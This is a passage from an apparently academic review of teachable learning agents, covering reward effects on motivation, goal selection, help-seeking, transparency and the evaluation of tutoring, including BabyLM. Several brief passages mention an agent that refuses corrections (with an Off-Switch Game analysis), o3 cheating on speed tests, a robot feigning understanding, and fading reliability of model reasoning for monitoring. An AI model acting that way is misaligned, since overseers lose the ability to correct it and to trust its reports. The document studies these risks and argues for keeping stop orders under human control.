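The other warning is that rewards can reduce a child's existing interest in an activity. In 1973 Lepper, Greene and Nisbett chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate, others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest got none. One to two weeks later, when the pens were back in the classroom and nobody offered a reward, the children who had drawn for a certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1%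 for those who had been surprised with one and 16.7% for those who had received none. The drawings they had made for the certificate were also worse than the other children's. Psychologists call this loss of interest the overjustification effect, on the theory that the children came to see the certificate as their reason for drawing.

Researchers then argued for decades about how general the effect is. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended their meta-analysis of about 100 studies, which found harm only in narrow and easily avoided conditions. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education*, called that analysis seriously flawed, partly because it included dull tasks, in which people have little interest to lose. Their own 1999 meta-analysis of 128 studies found that expected tangible rewards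 reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Cameron and Pierce did find harm when people expected a prize just for doing the task, which is the condition in the drawing study. *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?* summarises a meta-analysis in which praise increased motivation and unexpected rewards had no effect. Most other rewards reduced motivation, though much less when researchers asked people about their interest than when they watched what people chose to do. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, almost all this research used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. There is therefore good evidence that a promised prize can make people less interested in an activity they enjoy, but little evidence about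 anything like a job.

Psychologists also disagree about the cause. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* describes the theory that a reward does harm when it makes people feel less in control of what they do, and that praise helps because it makes them feel competent. Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, think ordinary conditioning can explain both the increases and the decreases. If they are right, a machine that learns from reward might show the effect too.

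### Whether a reinforcement learner would do the same

Suppose a robot gets a toy with four buttons after the father has made one of them squeak. It values the squeak at 1 and the untried buttons at 0. It presses the best button it knows 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. In 20 presses, it will discover the functions of about 1.2 of the other three buttons on average. A robot that pressed only at random would nearly always discover all three.

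So a demonstration reduces this robot's exploration, but for a different reason than it reduces a child's. The robot would form the same estimates if the father had broken off his lesson or leaned on the button by accident. To reproduce the children's behaviour, it would need to infer that a tutor who has finished has probably shown everything, as in the earlier calculation about omissions. A tutor can help a robot that makes this inference by saying "There's more to find", but the simpler robot needs its designer to make it explore more.

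With rewards, the simplest learner predicts no harm at all. Suppose a robot gives itself a reward of 1 for balancing a block and 0.8 for stacking, and the father adds 1 for balancing. The robot comes to value balancing at 2. When he stops, each further attempt moves the estimate towards the reward it actually gets:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

With α at 0.1 and r back at 1, the estimate falls from 2 to 1.9, then 1.81, and so on towards 1. It never falls below 1, so the robot keeps preferring balancing to stacking. *Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context* describes psychological theories that also treat motives as additive, and the drawing study is evidence against them.

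More complicated learners can lose interest, though. One that seeks learning progress may practise so much for the father's reward that it masters balancing and has no more progress to make. A child could hardly have mastered drawing in six minutes, so haste is a more plausible explanation. If the father rewards each attempt, the robot may rush, and rushed attempts might bring only 0.2 of its own reward. Once the father's rewards stop, it values balancing at 0.2, switches to stacking and never finds out that careful balancing is still worth 1. The poor quality of the drawings children made for a certificate fits this explanation.

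An agent that treats rewards as messages could also take the offer of a reward as evidence that a task is dull. Suppose it thinks a task has an 80% chance of being interesting, and that people offer rewards for 60% of dull tasks and 15% of interesting ones. An offer then lowers that chance to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.12), or 50%. A surprise reward comes too late to be an inducement, so it is much weaker evidence that the task is dull, which matches the result with the surprise certificates.

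None of these mechanisms involves a wish for independence, so a robot may stop balancing when the tutor's rewards stop without having such a wish. To find the cause, a designer can compare it with a robot that practised equally often without those rewards. If both lose interest, the practice was the cause. As a simple precaution, the designer can have the agent estimate the tutor's rewards separately from its own, so that it can drop the tutor's estimate when the tutor stops and keep its own.

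### How an agent comes by its goals

An agent that picks goals by learning progress compares its present success rate with an earlier one. In this example it chooses in proportion to the size of the change, except that it makes a fifth of its choices at random:

| Goal | Earlier | Now | Size of change | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks side by side | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 4% |
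| Stack of two | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Stack of three | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 52% |
| Pyramid | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Stack of five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |

The pyramid gets attention because the agent is getting worse at it. But the score depends on good estimates. If the agent's true success rate stays at one half and it compares ten old attempts with ten new ones, chance alone will change the measured rate by about 0.18 on average, so the agent would keep returning to a goal at which it isn't improving.

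MAGELLAN reduces this problem by sharing information between similar goals. Gaven and colleagues tested it in a text world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of the 25,000 goals in training, 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average for goals its agent had never tried, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate count for each goal. An agent still learned faster than MAGELLAN's when its designers had sorted the goals into groups and set the impossible ones apart.

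Learning progress measures only whether the agent is improving. A robot getting better at prising the cover off a smoke alarm gets the same score as one getting better at building pyramids. A tutor can correct for this by influencing which goals the agent considers or how it chooses between them.

In IMAGINE, the agent gets goals from a tutor's descriptions of what it does. When the agent happens to pick up a flower, the simulated tutor might say, "You grasped a red rose." The agent stores the sentence with a record of what it did. From many such pairs, it learns a function that detects whether a situation matches a sentence. It can then practise "grasp a red rose" alone, rewarding itself when the function detects a match. It also makes up goals by swapping words that occur in similar sentences. If it has heard about grasping a red rose and a blue lamp, it can try to grasp a blue rose. Swapping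 words can also produce impossible goals, such as "grow a lamp".

The tutor never tells IMAGINE what to do, but influences its goals by choosing what to describe. If the father comments on every tower but never on the robot's attempts to open the drawer, the robot gets a named goal for building towers but not for opening the drawer, though he may not realise that he is teaching it anything.

DECSTR gets its goals before it learns any language. Like GANGSTR, it starts with two relations between blocks, "close to" and "above", and practises arrangements by itself. A simulated tutor then describes what DECSTR has done, and DECSTR learns from these descriptions to generate arrangements that fit a sentence. Many arrangements fit "Put the red block close to the blue block", since the green block may be anywhere. DECSTR can choose whichever needs the fewest moves, and if it fails, it can try another.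 But a tutor can only name things that the two relations can express. For example, descriptions can't teach DECSTR to put a block down gently, because it can't represent force.

### Asking a language model what to learn

A designer could avoid hand-made relations by asking a language model to propose goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* tested five models in a game that 175 people had already played. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to brew and guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contain clues to others. Players are not paid for learning the recipes, and after 144 turns they take a surprise test on all of them.

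People tried different potions, learned recipes gradually and then often rehearsed them in a cycle. They were right on 40% of their turns, and on 64% of the test questions about potions they had practised. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people while they could choose potions, but did worse on the test because they tended to find an easy recipe and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, though it did much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also chose differently from people.

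Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, getting nearly all the test recipes right and choosing hard potions about as often as people did, although its runs varied less than people do. Asking models to reason step by step or to act as student participants did not make their choices reliably humanlike. Newer models have replaced all of these. Gemini's result suggests that the failure to explore isn't built into language models.

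The researchers point out that choosing goals as people do isn't necessarily the right target. For a teachable robot, the tendency to repeat easy successes is more worrying. A robot whose language model always proposed another stack of two would look competent but learn almost nothing. Its designer should test it on goals it didn't choose, since that kind of test revealed the problem in the potion game.

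### Obeying, taking turns and weighing

The simplest rule is for the agent to do whatever the tutor asks, such as building a pyramid. GANGSTR follows this rule, which makes its behaviour easy to predict. But the agent then practises alone only when the tutor isn't asking for anything, and agents with a tutor in every episode learned more slowly than those with more time to practise alone.

A fixed ratio protects that time. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, describes SGIM-D, a method that switches between exploring and imitating a tutor at a set frequency. A robot arm used it to learn to place the float of a fishing rod anywhere on a surface, and combining exploration with imitation widened the range of positions it reached. Part of the benefit came from how people demonstrate. When they guided the arm, each joint moved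 steadily in one direction, and the movements were mostly scaled versions of one another, so the robot could easily generalise from them. But a fixed schedule takes no account of whether the tutor is still useful. It also delays urgent requests, such as "get off the cable", until the tutor's next turn.

The agent can instead learn when help is worth having. In Nguyen's SGIM-ACTS, it scores each way of learning, σ, for each goal, ω:

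score(σ, ω) = κ(σ) × progress(σ, ω)

Progress is what the agent has recently gained by learning that goal in that way. Nguyen calls κ the cost of a strategy, but because the formula multiplies by it, it has to be smaller when the tutor's time is more expensive. For a stack of four, the scores might be:

| Way of learning | Progress | κ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise alone | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
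| Ask the father when he is free | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Ask the father while he is cooking | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Ask the brother | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 |

The robot should ask the father when he is free and practise alone while he cooks. In Nguyen's experiments, a learner of this kind also coped with a teacher who kept repeating a few demonstrations, because it could switch to a better way of learning. Learning the scores takes time, though. With two tutors who each offer two kinds of help with ten goals, the robot has 40 scores to learn, which would take 400 attempts at ten per score. Sharing estimates between similar goals, as MAGELLAN does, should reduce the number of attempts.

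Nguyen's learner decides when to ask for help, which is a different problem from deciding what to do when somebody else asks for something. A designer could extend the idea by adding a weight w for requests:

score(goal) = progress(goal) + w × request(goal)

Here the request term is 1 if the father has asked for the goal and 0 otherwise. If he asks for the pyramid, which offers progress of 0.1, and balancing offers 0.3, the robot builds the pyramid only when w is above 0.2. Varying w is one way to produce the differences in teachability that Sigaud and colleagues expect between agents.

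The robot could also learn w, raising it for tutors whose requests have led to progress. This is a good way to choose between lessons, but the robot shouldn't use it to decide whether to follow an order. Otherwise it would learn to ignore a father who mostly asks for chores, because fetching his glasses for the fiftieth time brings no progress, and neither does getting off the cable.

### A learner that can decline

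The case for some independence is strong. An agent that practises its own goals becomes more capable than one that only follows its tutor, and one that can object may save its tutor from a mistake or resist a malicious tutor. But an agent that is free to refuse lessons may also refuse corrections. If one of its goals is wrong, the score it uses to judge the correction may be wrong for the same reason.

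Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that uncertainty gives a robot some reason to accept correction. Suppose the robot wants to take the finished pyramid apart to practise. It is 60% sure that the father won't mind, and the result is worth +1 if he doesn't and −1 if he does. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 on average. If the robot lets him stop it, and he always judges correctly, it gets +1 when he doesn't mind and 0 when he does. That averages 0.6, so the robot does better by leaving him in control.

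The argument weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the father less reliable. If he judges correctly with probability c, leaving him in control is worth 0.6c − 0.4(1 − c), which exceeds 0.2 only when c is above 0.6. A robot that is 95% sure would need him to be right more than 95% of the time. The same rule is sensible for weighing his advice about which block fits a gap, but it has a serious flaw when applied to corrections, because a robot that has confidently learned the wrong thing will not accept correction when it most needs it.

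A designer can avoid some of this conflict by having the robot treat different kinds of request differently. The robot can weigh a suggestion about what to practise against its own learning progress. When its owner gives it a task, it should normally do the task and then return to its own goal, though it can mention that it was about to master something. It should obey "stop" and "undo that" from an authorised person without weighing them against its own goals. This reduces exploration only slightly, because people seldom need to say either unless the robot is doing something it shouldn't.

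A robot that freezes at "stop" while holding a pan of hot oil may cause an accident, so stopping has to mean getting to a safe state. Someone also has to decide who is authorised to give the order, and an authorised person can still give a harmful one. Even so, it is safer for a robot to obey every order to stop than every order to start, because misusing a stop order usually makes the robot useless rather than dangerous.

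Engineers can program these priorities directly into a robot that selects goals in a separate piece of code. If an agent is mostly a language model, developers have to train the model to follow them. o3's cheating on speed tests suggests that a model can identify what its user wants and still do something else. The experiments with GANGSTR and Nguyen's robots don't show how well either approach works, because GANGSTR always obeyed and Nguyen's robots chose when to ask.

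Learning progress can also mislead the robot when the tutor interrupts it. Suppose the robot opens a drawer successfully 80% of the time, and the father starts stopping half its attempts. If the robot records these as failures, its success rate falls to 40%. A learning-progress score based on the size of the change then rises to 0.4, and the robot tries the drawer more often because he keeps stopping it. The robot should leave interrupted attempts out of its success rate and record them separately as evidence that he doesn't want the drawer opened.

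## Showing the tutor what the learner has understood

Suppose the father teaches the robot to start every pyramid with the biggest block. The robot gets this right four times, so he moves on to the second level. But the biggest block in his set is also the only blue one, and the robot has learned to start with the blue block. He now gives it the wrong help, because its four correct attempts looked the same as if it had understood.

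Wood, Bruner and Ross argued in 1976 that a tutor needs a theory of the task and a theory of how this particular pupil performs. The tutor has to get the second from the pupil. In their study, the tutor's demonstrations were often tidier versions of something the child had just tried, or seemed to have tried, so the tutor first had to see the child's attempt or guess at it.

Sigaud and colleagues therefore describe tutoring as an exchange in which both tutor and learner send and receive signals. A learner can be transparent through actions, by attempting the task or copying the tutor, or through messages, by asking questions or saying what it has understood. An attempt shows what the learner can do but often fits several explanations, as with the blue block, while a message can single out one explanation, though the learner may be wrong about what it has understood.

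Their checklist lists IMAGINE and GANGSTR as having transparency through action, which is generous. When both partners are programs, the checklist counts it as present if the tutor reacts to what the learner does, but GANGSTR's tutor could simply look up what the agent had discovered.

### How children show that they are stuck

Children give signs of uncertainty before they can talk about it. In *12- and 24-Month-Old Infants’ Search Behavior Under Informational Uncertainty*, Kim, Sodian and Proust (2020) hid an object in one of three places and varied how much the children could know about its location. The less they could know, the longer they waited before searching. The review *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study that followed 64 American children. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned their palms up to signal not knowing something, and the phrase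 "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months.

A parent might notice a pause or a gesture that the child never meant as a message. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) tested whether children can ask for help on purpose. They had 80 children aged 20 months remember which of two boxes held a toy. After a delay of 3 to 12 seconds, the child pointed to a box. In some trials a curtain blocked the view while the experimenter hid the toy, so the child could only guess. The researchers had taught half the children that they could turn to their parent for help instead of pointing.

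When these children did point, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others (p = .03). They gave fewer wrong answers in total but not more right ones, so they seem to have asked mainly when they would otherwise have made a mistake. The 21 who asked at least once in both kinds of trial asked more often when the curtain had blocked their view. When it hadn't, they asked more often after longer delays.

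Fourteen of the 40 children who could ask for help never did. They were right 56% of the time, no better than the children without the option, while those who asked were right 72% of the time. The silent children may have been overconfident, or may not have understood that they could ask. Either way, a tutor would have been wrong to take their silence as a sign of knowledge. The children without the option, who had not been taught to ask, sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often in difficult trials. Children of this age apparently need to learn that help is available before they use it well.

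A request can also show what the learner thinks has gone wrong. In *Is it me or the world?* (Gweon and Schulz, 2010), an experimenter pressed a button on a green toy and it played music. She then gave each child, aged about 16 months, either that toy or a yellow one that looked the same apart from its colour. Neither toy worked for the child, because the green one had a hidden switch that the soft tray of the child's chair didn't press, and the yellow one had no music player. Of the 14 children with the green toy, which they had just seen working, 10 turned to their parent for help first. Only 3 of the 14 with the yellow toy did, and the other 11 first reached for a third toy. Parents had been told only to smile and nod, and observers found no difference between the groups in how much the parents encouraged them to ask.

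A robot could make the same distinction. If the father has just balanced a block that the robot keeps dropping, its grip is probably at fault and it should ask him for help. If nobody has ever balanced that block, it should try another one first.

Older children ask more precisely. In *Introspection on uncertainty and judicious help-seeking during the preschool years*, 125 children aged three to five did the same picture task alone and with a helper. They asked for help more often in the trials where they had been less confident alone. In an experiment reported in *Children's questions* (2007), 67 four-year-olds had to work out which of two things was in a box. Those who could ask questions were more likely to get it right, and they asked things like "does it purr?" as readily as they asked about colour. The same work found that children kept asking when they didn't get an informative answer,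 so they wanted information and not just attention.

In *Young Children's Help‐Seeking as Active Information Gathering* (2016), preschoolers who were worse at assembling toys asked for help more often. This can be true even if, as Wood observed, children who know less are less likely to ask when they are stuck. A child who gets stuck ten times and asks four times asks more often than one who gets stuck twice and asks both times, but still struggles through six problems without telling anyone.

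### Making actions and guesses clear

Human-robot interaction researchers call a movement legible if an observer can tell its goal early on. Suppose a red and a blue block lie close together and the robot reaches for the blue one. If the arm follows a straight path, its position halfway along might be only 1.5 times as likely when the robot is reaching for blue as when it is reaching for red. If the father thought both blocks equally likely at the start, he now puts the chance of blue at 0.6. If the robot instead swings out on the blue side, along a path it takes nine times as often for blue as for red, he can put the chance at 0.9 and stop the arm in time if he wants red. The drawback is a longer movement.

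The "pragmatic" learner in Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' simulation had a similar incentive, since it earned extra reward when it could infer its own goal from its behaviour. But a movement that is distinctive to the robot observing itself may not be distinctive to a human tutor, so designers have to test whether people can infer the goal too.

Even a perfectly legible movement shows only which block the robot is reaching for. It wouldn't expose the mistake about blue blocks, because the father would see it go for the biggest block, as he expected.

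Reporting confidence has the same weakness. The report is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the robot is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The father could then watch closely when the robot is 70% sure and leave it alone when it is 99% sure. But a robot that has only considered rules about colour will be nearly certain that blue goes first, since that rule has never failed. Its confidence measures how well the blue rule compares with the other rules it has considered, and "biggest" may not be among them.

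The robot should state its guess as a rule that goes beyond the case in front of it. "I start with the blue one" takes a second to say, and the tutor can correct it at once. He would learn nothing new from "I start with this one." If two rules fit equally well, the robot should mention both.

### When a question is worth asking

A robot that asks about everything is tiresome, and one that never asks makes avoidable mistakes. It should ask when the expected improvement in its decision is greater than the cost to the tutor:

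Σ P(answer) × max E[U(x) | answer] − max E[U(x)] > c

Here U(x) is the value of taking action x, E is the average over what the robot thinks might be true, and c is the value lost to the interruption, in the same units. The first term is the value the robot expects if it hears the answer before choosing, and the second is the value it expects if it chooses now.

Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the father wants the blue block next and 30% sure that he wants the red one. Placing the right block is worth 1, and placing the wrong one is worth −2 because the father then has to take the pyramid apart. Placing blue now is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. If he always answers correctly, asking first raises this to 1, a gain of 0.9. The robot should ask if interrupting him subtracts 0.2, but not if he is on the phone and it subtracts 1.

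When the robot is 95% sure, placing blue is worth 0.85, so the gain from asking falls to 0.15 and the robot shouldn't ask even when the tutor is free. The gain also falls if the tutor's answers are unreliable. If he is right only 80% of the time and the robot is 70% sure, asking is worth 0.4 on average. That is 0.3 more than placing blue without asking, which is still enough to justify asking when he is free.

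This calculation covers a single block. If the answer would settle a rule the robot will use twenty times, and the robot is unlikely to learn that rule another way, even the gain of 0.15 could add up to about 3. The robot should therefore ask "Do you always want blue next?" more readily than "Do you want blue now?". It should also raise c after each question, since a sixth interruption in ten minutes is worse than the first. For comparison, toddlers in *Growing Communicators* sought information or help from their caregivers about five times an hour.

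The rule depends on the robot's own estimate of its uncertainty, so it never prompts the robot to ask a question when it is confident but wrong. The robot with the blue rule would not ask, like the 14 children who never did.

### What people think a learning robot is doing

Tutors also bring their own ideas of how a machine learns. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first interviewed nine people as they watched videos of a simple reinforcement learner learning to cross a grid without falling into holes in the ice. The participants talked about its goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. One described it as realising that it couldn't take the first two rows and wondering about the third, but the program stored a value for each move in each square and did not wonder about its route. Another thought it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although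 its reward had no term for safety.

The researchers then recruited 34 people online and showed them two simulated robots. One cleaned dirt from a room with vases in it, and the other, a robot arm, pushed a box of medicine across a table. Participants watched three clips of each robot, from early, midway and late in its training. After each clip, they answered an open question on each of the four themes, which gave 816 responses. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned rose over time. They also correctly judged that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm was ahead later.

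So people may be better at judging how much a robot has learned than what it has learned. But Hilpert and colleagues did not check each inference against the program, and their questions invited some of these answers. They asked in interviews what was going on in the agent's "brain", and in the survey what goals the robot had, although some people replied that it had none.

These beliefs affect how the father teaches. If he thinks the robot cares about vases, he won't teach it to avoid them. He may also use praise to tell the robot something, when its program only adds the praise to a score. A robot could correct such beliefs by stating its goal and which kinds of help it can use.

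### When people would step in

After every clip, the same 34 people also said how they would help the robot learn the task better. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed these 204 answers in *Teaching is a Process*. Their TOSS framework divides a teaching decision into a trigger, an objective, a signal and a strategy.

The trigger is the behaviour that makes someone want to step in. People judged it by whether it was a pattern or a one-off, whether it was good or bad compared with the robot's earlier attempts or with what the task required, and whether they wanted it. One person may therefore praise a clumsy push because it is better than last week's, while another corrects it because it falls short of what the task requires. A robot can help its tutor make both comparisons by reporting "two out of ten last week, five today", and it can also say whether a mistake was unusual.

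The objective could be better movement, success at part of the task, or knowledge. To achieve it, people suggested five kinds of signal:

| Signal | What someone suggested |
|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Praise the robot when it turns towards the dirt |
| Corrective advice | Slow the arm down and stop it moving sideways |
| Demonstration | Put the robot behind the medicine and push |
| Information | Give it a map of the dirt and furniture |
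| Withholding | Leave everything alone once it starts to learn the best path |

Withholding makes a tutor's silence even harder to interpret. Some people kept quiet to let the robot explore, others because they thought it had mastered the task, and one because they had run out of ideas ("I have reached the end of my wisdom"). A robot can't tell which reason applies from silence alone. After a long silence, it could say that it is still stuck, which would matter to the tutor who had run out of ideas and correct anyone who thought it had finished.

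An ordinary feedback button could not convey many of the suggestions. Besides coaching the robot, people wanted to redesign it with better sensors or a gripper, or to make the task easier by removing vases. A learner that can take in only rewards also cannot use a map.

The researchers deliberately gave participants no way to intervene, because tutors who interact with a robot start to adapt to its faults, and they wanted to see what people would do before that happened. But the father will have to adapt, and the study can't show how. The "demonstrations" were written descriptions, and no robot responded to any of the advice, so we don't know whether it would have worked. The sample was also small, 26 of the 34 participants were men, and one researcher did most of the coding. The list of signals is a good reminder of what an interface might need to accept, but it doesn't show how often real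 tutors would use each one.

### Seeming to understand

A learner that can talk can mislead its tutor in a new way, by repeating an instruction it hasn't understood. The father says "the biggest one goes at the bottom", and the robot replies "Got it, the biggest one goes at the bottom". Suppose the robot gives this reply 95% of the time when it has understood and 80% of the time when it hasn't. If the father initially thought it equally likely that the robot had or hadn't understood, the reply should raise his estimate that it has only from 50% to about 54%.

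A tutor can better check whether a robot has learned to pick the biggest block, rather than the blue one, by using a new set in which the biggest block is red. A robot that had learned to pick the blue block would reach for it, and the tutor would see the mistake. If a robot that has understood passes this test 90% of the time and one that hasn't passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the tutor's estimate of the probability that the robot has understood from 0.5 to 0.82.

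*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, applies this idea to conversations with simulated learners. It compares each of the learner's replies with what the learner could do before and what the tutor has just said. If the tutor has supplied the key idea, agreeing with it or repeating it earns no credit. The learner has to produce something new, such as its own explanation or an application of the idea. A tutor can therefore lead a learner to the correct answer and still get no credit for changing what the learner can do.

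Even an explanation in the learner's own words may not match what it does. A robot can have one system that picks blocks and a language model that describes the choice, and the language model may produce "I look for the biggest" because that is what people usually say about pyramids. A tutor also cannot rely on the reasoning that a language model writes out as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), finds that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what current models are doing. The father should ask the robot for its rule, then pick a set of blocks where that rule and his own lead to different choices.

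## Testing whether the teaching helped

If the robot picks the biggest block from a new set, the father knows that it has learned his rule. He doesn't know whether his lessons helped, because it might have learned the rule just as quickly without them. To find out, an engineer has to train a second robot without the father and keep everything else equal. This is difficult because a lesson also gives the robot more data, training and time.

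### Choosing what to measure

"Teaching helps" can mean at least four things, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

| Claim | Measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns faster | Experience needed to reach 80% success | Leaving demonstrations out of the count |
| It ends up better | Success after a fixed amount of training | Stopping while the untaught robot is still improving |
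| It learns something more general | Success with blocks and goals that never came up in lessons | Test goals that closely resemble the lessons |
| It is easier to teach | The tutor's minutes, signals and repeated corrections before the robot reaches 80% | Counting button presses but not time spent watching |

The tutor should be absent during all these tests. Repeating them a week later would also show whether further practice has overwritten the lesson.

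One simple measure of teachability is the gain per minute of the tutor's time:

teachability = (success after lessons − success after equal training alone) / minutes of tutoring

Suppose one robot succeeds 60% of the time after training without lessons and 80% after training that includes 20 minutes of lessons, a gain of one percentage point per minute. Another goes from 20% to 50% with the same help, a gain of 1.5 points per minute. The second robot is more teachable but still succeeds less often, so the engineer should report each robot's success rates with and without lessons as well as its gain per minute.

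### Counting everything the learner received

In a hypothetical comparison, one robot practises stacking for 1,000 attempts of ten moves each and then succeeds in 60% of tests. A second robot does the same practice but also watches a father give 200 demonstrations, and it succeeds in 72%. The demonstrations seem to have added 12 percentage points. But the father works slowly, taking 20 moves each time, so the second robot has learned from 4,000 more moves than the first. To match that total, the engineer trains a third robot alone for 1,400 attempts.

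| Training | Moves to learn from | Father's time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | 10,000 | none | 60% |
| 1,000 attempts and 200 demonstrations | 14,000 | 100 minutes | 72% |
| 1,400 attempts | 14,000 | none | 72% |

The gain disappears when both robots get the same amount of data. The father's 100 minutes of teaching saved the robot 400 attempts, which could still be worthwhile if failed attempts break things. The lessons therefore support the claim that the robot needs fewer attempts of its own, but not that it learns more from the same amount of data. The engineer should also give both robots equal computing. If the taught robot trains on each demonstration fifty times, the untaught one should get as many extra training steps.

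A full comparison also needs a robot that learns only from the tutor, because a mixture of lessons and practice can beat either alone, as it did with GANGSTR. Another useful control is a robot that gets recorded hints the tutor gave a different robot. It gets the same number of hints, but they aren't chosen in response to its own mistakes. If it learns as well as a robot that gets tailored hints, the tailoring didn't help.

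### Finding out which part helped

Researchers often introduce a better tutor and a better learner together. If the new pair outperforms the old pair, either change could be responsible. To separate their effects, researchers need to test all four combinations of old and new tutor and learner, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues did with simulated robots.

Researchers can test which parts of a system help by removing one component at a time and retraining the system. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) describes a system in which a student model tries out words, a teacher model demonstrates them, and a reward depends on the student's stage of development. The system sped up word learning, and controlled experiments showed that both the student's attempts and the teacher's demonstrations mattered.

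Removing one component at a time can hide a component's value when another does the same job. GANGSTR's rehearsal mattered much less when the tutor was often present, so an experiment with only frequent tutoring would have made rehearsal look almost unnecessary. Testing every combination of six components would take 2⁶, or 64, versions of the system. A smaller experiment could test the full system, the six versions with one component missing, and a few versions without pairs that seem to overlap.

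Replacing a component can also be better than removing it. If the robot learns less without the father's glance, it may have needed the glance only as a cue for when to watch. A beep at the same moment instead of the glance would test this, much as the shivering did in the gaze experiments.

### Simulated tutors and people

Most experiments on teachable agents use simulated tutors, which are inexpensive and give the same lesson every time. But the same people usually design both the tutor and the learner, and may base them on the same theory. A learner that assumes tutors follow a certain formula will do well with a tutor that follows it. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot, for example, did well with simulated teachers but not with people. Simulations can also lead researchers to underestimate human tutors, as when the Pac-Man volunteers taught better than the simulated expert.

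A test with people should use tutors who didn't build the robot and don't know which version they are teaching. Since people get better at teaching with practice, half should start with one version and half with the other. The tutors should also be free to teach badly, get bored and give up, because owners will do the same.

The analysis has to allow for the fact that lessons from the same tutor resemble each other. If N is the total number of lessons, m the number per tutor, and ρ the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tutors, the lessons are worth only this many independent ones:

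N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 tutors giving 50 lessons each and ρ at 0.1, the 1,000 lessons provide about as much information as 169 independent ones. That equivalent number can't exceed 200 however many lessons these 20 tutors give, so recruiting more tutors is better than asking each one for more lessons.

Simulation is still a cheap way to discard poor designs. The engineer can check a simulated tutor by building it from the behaviour of half the volunteers, then seeing whether it ranks the learners in the same order as the other half do.

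### A competition with a word budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits how many words entrants can use to train a language model. Its two main tracks, described in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), allow fewer than 100 million words ("Strict") and fewer than 10 million ("Strict-Small"). One aim is to find out which features of human learning make it so efficient. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* that most children encounter no more than 100 million words by age 12, while large language models train on about 10 trillion.

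In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added an interaction track, in which a small student model could learn from a larger teacher model. Under the rules described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the teacher could correct, grade or talk to the student, but not reveal its internal workings or the probabilities it gave to words. The student could train on at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and generate at most 100 million of its own.

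The rules limited repetition but not computing. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) explains that, by some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child does. The budget also leaves out the text the teacher trained on. That is reasonable in a model of childhood, because parents can already talk, but an engineer comparing the total resources used would have to include it.

Four participants entered ten models in the interaction track. The overall score averages one score for language tasks and another for likeness to people, which includes predicting how long people take to read a word.

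| Model | Teacher | Language tasks | Likeness to people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the interaction track | yes | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Organisers' interaction baseline | yes | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, Strict baseline | no | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-BERT, best Strict baseline | no | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction with a teacher was "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora". But GPT-BERT has a different and better design than the winner, so the six-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of teaching. GPT-2 is a fairer comparison because it has the same architecture as the winner. The winner beat GPT-2 by 1.4 points overall but did slightly worse on the language tasks.

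In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced that the 2026 round would have no separate interaction track. The track had attracted too few entries, and none had beaten the models in the Strict track. Entrants in the main tracks may now use a teacher, which can give at most 100 million rewards in Strict and 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers also cleaned the training text because small models trained on the old version sometimes produced hate speech, which made it hard to keep a conversation with a teacher going.

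### What the student models learned

The winning entry shows how much depends on what researchers count. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a student model continue the opening of a fairy tale. The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, graded each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the student to get higher grades, with a bonus for longer stories.

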